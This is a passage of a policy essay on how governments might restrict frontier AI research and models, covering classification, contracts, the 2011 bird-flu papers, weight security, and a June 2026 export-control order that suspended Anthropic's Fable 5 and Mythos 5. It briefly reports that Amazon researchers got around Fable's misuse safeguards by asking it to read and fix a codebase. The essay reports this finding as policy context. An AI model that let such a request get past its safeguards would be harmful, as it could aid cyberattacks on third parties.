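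Government contracts could make it harder or easier for a company to resist. The Phasorphone's inventors could defy the NSA partly because they had turned down its money. An AI company that sells to the armed forces has more to lose by resisting, but the government also has more to lose if the company stops cooperating. University researchers who depend on grants are more vulnerable to pressure, and Adleman's case suggests that officials would apply it through the funding agencies first.

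Companies with foreign staff have a practical reason to resist a clearance rule, which could remove many of their researchers in a day. Those researchers would have to be careful about resisting it themselves. Stanford's lawyer worried about two graduate students who had only a weak claim on the university's protection. A student on a visa would have more to fear, and might drop a project without telling anyone why.

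The decline of open publication probably weakens resistance the most. Hellman could speak at a conference and dare the government to act, but an engineer whose employer already forbids her to publish has no paper for officials to suppress, and reporters may never hear of the restriction. The public would notice only when officials tried to silence a university or withdraw a model that people were already using.

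The government might also find it easier to explain the danger. Inman could not give examples without telling foreign governments which of their codes he could read. Officials who want to restrict an AI method can show what a finished model does, although they would still have to connect the harm to that method. But the NSA knew more about codes than the people it wanted to regulate, and these officials would have no equivalent agency, because most experts on frontier training work for the companies.

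AI has so many researchers that a voluntary review of all their papers would be unlikely to last as long as the one for cryptography. A private agreement with a handful of large companies would be much easier to arrange. The companies could accept secrecy in return for contracts and protection from theft, without a vote in Congress. Universities and open-source developers would not be part of the agreement, and might learn of it only when a company asked its former employees not to discuss their work.

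## Choosing a narrower control

A government worried about AI can use narrower controls than making the whole subject secret. It can classify research it funds, write conditions into contracts, restrict exports, require companies to guard their model weights, or ask scientists and journals to withhold some information. In June 2026, the United States used export controls to force two of Anthropic's frontier models off the market for nearly three weeks.

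### Research the government pays for

Ordinary classification works well for a training method that a national laboratory discovers, because the researchers may well have clearances already. It does not cover an identical method that a company developed with its own money, so officials who want that method kept secret have to negotiate with the company.

They usually do so through a contract. An agency that buys a model or funds research can require the developer to vet its staff, secure its files and submit papers for review. But a contract binds only those who sign it, and the two sides may come to disagree. Early in 2026 Anthropic insisted on safeguards against the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, as The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and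 Fable* recounts. A company that objected to a secrecy clause might get similar treatment or sell to someone else.

University research on federal grants is harder, because universities expect to publish and agencies control the money. In August 1982 the Defense Department raised objections just before an optics conference in San Diego, and speakers withdrew about 100 unclassified papers. That autumn a National Academy of Sciences panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, recommended leaving most university research open. It would have allowed limited restrictions, short of classification, on a technology that met all of these conditions:

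- It was developing rapidly, with little time between basic science and application.
- It had direct military uses, or had both civilian and military uses and involved production techniques.
- The Soviet Union would soon gain a significant military benefit from it.
- The United States was the only source, or the other sources were friendly countries with equally secure controls.

Frontier AI is developing rapidly, and one could argue that China would soon benefit from its military uses. But the United States is not the only source, since Chinese laboratories publish their own methods. The panel's test would not have restricted most AI research at universities for this reason.

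President Reagan chose a simpler rule in National Security Decision Directive 189, issued in 1985. It applies to government-funded *fundamental research*, meaning basic and applied work in science and engineering whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely. An agency that wants to control the results for national security must classify the research, and it is supposed to consider whether to do so before awarding the grant. It may not impose a lesser restriction unless a statute provides for one. Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, confirmed after the attacks of September 11, 2001 that the directive still applied.

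This protects researchers from officials who would like a paper changed but cannot say why. It also forces a moderately worried official to either classify the work or leave it unrestricted. Many universities do no classified research on campus, so classification may end a project there. Deciding whether to classify a project before awarding the grant also suits AI badly, because people may not know that a method is dangerous until a student has run the experiment.

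The directive does not cover proprietary research, which includes most work on frontier models. A company therefore gets no protection from it.

### The bird flu papers

Scientists can also agree among themselves to hold results back. A difficult case arose in 2011, after two teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The natural virus rarely infects people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The US National Institutes of Health had funded both, and neither project was classified.

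Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*. An American biosecurity board that gives non-binding advice read both manuscripts. In December 2011 it recommended publishing the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. The editors were willing to consider this if the government found a way to give the details to scientists who had a good reason to see them. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a sixty-day pause in experiments of this kind.

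The government never found a workable way to share the details. Laboratories in many countries would have needed them, and both freedom-of-information law and export rules caused problems. The export rules exempt openly published research, but not necessarily research that someone has deliberately withheld. In February a meeting at the World Health Organization in Geneva favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. At the end of March the American board considered revised manuscripts and changed its mind, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by twelve votes to six on Fouchier's. The Dutch government also required Fouchier to get an export licence for his manuscript, and he applied under protest before the papers appeared in *Nature* in May and *Science* in June.

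Restraint held up the second paper for about six months after the board's first recommendation, about as long as the injunction held up Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb. It also began late, because Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011. The pause in experiments went better and lasted about a year, six times as long as the researchers had promised. It depended on a few dozen people who mostly knew one another, much as the voluntary review of cryptography papers did.

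AI researchers often post a paper online before any editor has seen it. A conference could still reject a dangerous paper, but by then anybody could have read it. Voluntary restraint is more likely to work inside a company, where a few managers decide what to publish and already have commercial reasons to publish less.

### Guarding the weights

A security rule for model weights would require a company to protect them to a standard it might not choose by itself. The rule would not depend on persuading anyone to keep quiet.

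The rule could limit how many people and machines hold a copy of a model's weights, and how fast data can leave those machines. Suppose, with invented figures, that the weights take up one terabyte and the developer caps outgoing traffic at one megabyte a second. A thief would need more than eleven days to copy the weights out through that connection, which would give the developer time to notice. The cap would have to leave room for the model's answers to paying customers, but text takes up little space.

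California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights, but it does not set a level of security they must reach. A federal law could set one and let inspectors test whether developers meet it. Such a law would bind only a few companies. Because it would not forbid anyone to publish an idea, it would avoid most of the free-speech limits that threaten a born-classified law, but it also would not stop an engineer from leaving with a training method in her head.

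### The order of June 12

Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, 2026, when Fable 5 had been available for a few days. Fable and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Fable was available to the public and has safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos lacked some of these safeguards and was available to a more limited group of users.

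The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including an Anthropic employee, could access either model, inside or outside the United States. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that night. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, called the letter the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

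Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and their report reached the government. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents the administration's case as described by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said the method could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. In his account, export control was a last resort.

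Anthropic disputed almost all of this in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company wrote that the letter gave no specific details of the danger. It had learned by word of mouth that the method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration it saw had found a few minor, known weaknesses that other public models could also find. Anthropic added that no company could currently make a model completely resistant to such methods, so recalling every model with a narrow weakness would essentially stop all new releases.

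The government published no assessment with the order, so outsiders had no good way to choose between these accounts. Both could be partly true, since a method that found only minor flaws in a demonstration might still worry someone who expected hackers to improve it.

On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos without a licence. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes his letter, which also restored access for foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. The department lifted the controls on both Mythos and Fable on June 30, after Anthropic added safeguards against the method Amazon found. The public began regaining access to Fable the next day.

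Eighteen days is short compared with the SILEX controls, which had lasted twenty years without a commercial plant, but it was long enough to hurt customers. Legion, an American legal software company with engineers in Canada, was using Fable to develop its product. It sued on June 23 and called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. Companies that sue often describe their losses in such terms, but Legion had no part in the dispute over Fable's safeguards.

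### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department can send one immediately, without public comment. It has often used these letters to stop American companies from selling chips or chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains. No earlier letter was known to cover every foreign national in the world.

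The letter, which Bloomberg published on June 16, cited two legal provisions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds problems with applying them to the order. One is a regulation on military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but the order also covered Canadians, and the letter did not identify any such use. The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It fits a frontier model better, but the department would still have to show that someone was exporting the model.

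Under the export rules, giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a *deemed export* to that person's country. A foreign engineer who can copy Anthropic's weights probably receives the technology in this sense. A customer who types a question into Fable sees only the answer, not the weights or the code. The Commerce Department wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology was not enough to count as an export, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

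The department's best reply may be to point to *distillation*, which means training one model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has warned that foreign laboratories do this. If a rival can acquire much of a model's ability this way, access to the model is not so different from access to the technology inside it. But the rules already allow a similar risk. A foreign person in the United States may receive a program's object code, even though a patient expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

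Rozenshtein considers a narrower theory, that a dangerous answer could be controlled technology if it contained information needed to build a cyber weapon. This might justify blocking certain answers, but the letter required a licence for the whole model. He also notes that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export control to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted whether existing law covered it. They might instead have wanted to clarify the law, so the bill is only moderate evidence of what the law already meant.

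No court is known to have decided the question. The Export Control Reform Act exempts the department from much of the ordinary law on challenging agencies, so a company mostly has to argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. Legion sued, arguing that officials had exceeded their powers, but a week later the government lifted the controls, which removed much of what Legion wanted a court to undo.

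For companies with foreign staff, export control has one advantage over a nuclear-style clearance system. Its rules do not count permanent residents as foreign persons, while the government normally gives nuclear clearances only to citizens. The June order still excluded engineers on temporary visas, and Rozenshtein points out that Anthropic might have needed some of them to fix the fault that worried the government.

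### The argument about licensing

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on June 26, the same day Lutnick eased the controls on Mythos. The company had delayed a full public launch at the government's request and, for the first time, agreed to let officials vet its partners one by one. Critics called the government's measures a "de facto licensing scheme", according to The Straits Times' *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the case for extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

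An executive order of June 2 asked developers to share their most capable models with the government before release. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the order also stated that nothing "in this section" authorised mandatory licensing or preclearance. That sentence limits only what officials can do under that section, and ten days later the Commerce Department acted under a different law.

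The department's officials then strengthened the critics' case. When Lutnick announced the end of the controls, he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that companies now knew it had "tools at our disposal" to limit models if they did not follow the procedure in the June order. A company that hears this may reasonably conclude that it needs permission, even if no statute requires it.

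S&P Global (2026) reported that Kessler also defended the department's process. Other departments review ordinary licence applications but had not reviewed the June 12 letter, and Kessler said the rules did not require them to. He denied that a telephone call had prompted the letter and said the government had assessed the risk itself, through a centre elsewhere in the Commerce Department. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that officials were making major policy through private letters instead of rules that applied to everyone.

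The government's strongest defence is that it had to act quickly. If Fable had made serious attacks easy, a public rulemaking lasting most of a year would have been useless. But the need for speed does not explain why the government gave so few reasons afterwards. Both Anthropic and its critics in the government accept that officials should be able to block a dangerous model. Anthropic wants Congress to establish a fair and transparent process for doing this, and the events of June are a reasonably good argument for one.

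R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, raises a different objection. It argues that export controls can work only where there are physical chokepoints, because officials track goods by serial number. The objection holds for open weights, which anyone can copy. It is weaker for a model on a company's own servers, since the company can switch it off, as Anthropic did within hours. The problem in June was that Anthropic could not switch the model off for foreigners alone.

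John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, said on June 30 that it would not be misplaced to call frontier models' capabilities "akin to digital nuclear weapons". He was talking about what finished models can do, and he did not propose to classify the research behind them. That same day, after eighteen days of talks, the government lifted its controls on Fable and let it return to general sale. No government would do that with nuclear weapons, so he very probably did not mean the comparison literally.

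The June measures controlled who could use particular models. The reported terms of the letter did not bar Anthropic's researchers from publishing a paper on how they had trained Fable, and a student elsewhere who discovered the same method would not have needed a licence to post it online.

### The framework that the government would not publish

The June 2 order provided for classified testing, under which the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models had enough cyber capability to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could let the government use these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Officials had until August 1 to write a voluntary framework explaining the arrangement.

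They finished the framework on time, but on August 3 the White House said it would not disclose the contents. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the tests and thresholds were classified but the framework itself was not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

Some of this secrecy is easy to defend because it stops developers from training models to pass the tests. A Semafor column also argued that the main purpose was to give the government early notice of what models could do, and that this was worth keeping private because it might help with cyber attack and defence. It acknowledged, though, that nobody approves medicines by secret methods. The case for secrecy holds for the tests but is much weaker for the rules on which companies take part and how officials choose the partners, because a smaller developer cannot prepare for a procedure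 it has never seen.

On August 7, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against the concentration of presidential power, filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework's text, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for it. It sued on September 1. *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* (Berg, 2026) reports that the complaint described a "secret de facto regulatory regime". The head of Legion gave a statement in support.

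*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) makes the group's case more strongly, claiming that the government set up the process without "legal authority of any kind". Nobody outside the government can know that, and a truly voluntary arrangement would need little authority. But if refusing to take part could bring an export control letter, the government should be able to explain what law allows it.

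On October 30 the government declined to release anything. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that it had reached an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. The government had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises its list of them:

- The framework itself runs to seven pages and has the date July 31.
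- A draft executive order from May is the only record that the government identified as covering its legal authority.
- The other 28 records, from June 25 to September 17, are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a covered model before release.

The messages show that officials were approving partners for more than a month before they finished the framework. The government said it had to protect the partners' names because they came from the companies' confidential customer lists.

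More oddly, it withheld the framework partly under a national security exemption that applies only to properly classified records, although by Constantin's account the framework was unclassified in August. Someone may have classified all or part of the framework later, or one of the two descriptions may be wrong. The 2009 order on classification lets officials classify a document after a member of the public has requested it, but only if a senior official directs the decision or takes part in it personally. As of early November, no court was known to have ruled on the government's reasons.

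Whatever a court decides, the secrecy covers the government's own procedures and its dealings with companies. A university researcher who invents a good test of a model's hacking ability can publish it, even if the National Security Agency secretly uses the same test.

### Matching the control to the problem

A drafter should start with what the government fears. If it fears that a foreign intelligence service will steal a model, a security standard addresses the theft directly. If it fears that foreign customers will misuse a model on an American company's servers, Congress could give the Commerce Department clear authority over remote access, set a deadline for the department to explain its decisions, and allow appeals. Ordinary classification is enough for a method discovered in a government laboratory.

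A company's unpublished training method needs a combination of controls. Security rules can protect the files, and export control can restrict what the company tells foreign staff if officials have put the method on a control list or sent a letter about it. But published research is generally exempt, so the company might need a licence to explain the method to an engineer on a temporary visa even though it could publish the method without one.

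Among the narrower controls, only a secrecy order could compel a private researcher without government money to keep her own discovery secret, and only if she applied for a patent. Otherwise, officials could ask her to wait, and she could refuse. A born-classified law would close this gap, but it would also bind everyone else who works on the subject.

| Control | Trigger | People bound | Duration | Review | Compensation | Can officials undo it? | Problem it fits |
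|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born-classified rule on the nuclear model | The subject, from creation | Everyone | Until officials declassify the information | Officials; a court if the government sues | Limited, mainly for patent rights | Yes, but often slowly | Private discoveries that someone wants to publish |
| Ordinary classification | An official's decision | People with ties to the government | Usually up to 10 or 25 years | Officials and an appeals panel | Normally none | Yes, by declassifying | Government research and test results |
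| Contract conditions | A signature | The parties and their staff | As long as the contract provides | Courts, as in other contract disputes | The contract price | Yes, by agreement | Work that the government buys or funds |
| Export control | A listed item or a letter to a company | Exporters; foreign persons lose access | Until the Commerce Department lifts it | Narrow review in court | Normally none | Yes; it took 18 days in June 2026 | Foreign access to weights and unpublished methods |
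| Required security for weights | A model above a legal threshold | Developers and the companies that host their models | While the model stays above the threshold | Inspectors and courts | Normally none; companies pay for the security | Yes, but nobody can undo a theft | Stolen models |
| Early government access, as in the 2026 framework | A developer's agreement | Developers that take part | Up to 30 days before release to other partners | No public procedure | None known | Yes, though a company that leaves may fear export control | Time to prepare for new cyber capabilities |
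| Voluntary restraint by journals | An editor's or adviser's concern | Only those who agree | About six months for the second H5N1 paper | Expert advice, with no legal appeal | None | Yes, by publishing | Small fields in which papers appear slowly |
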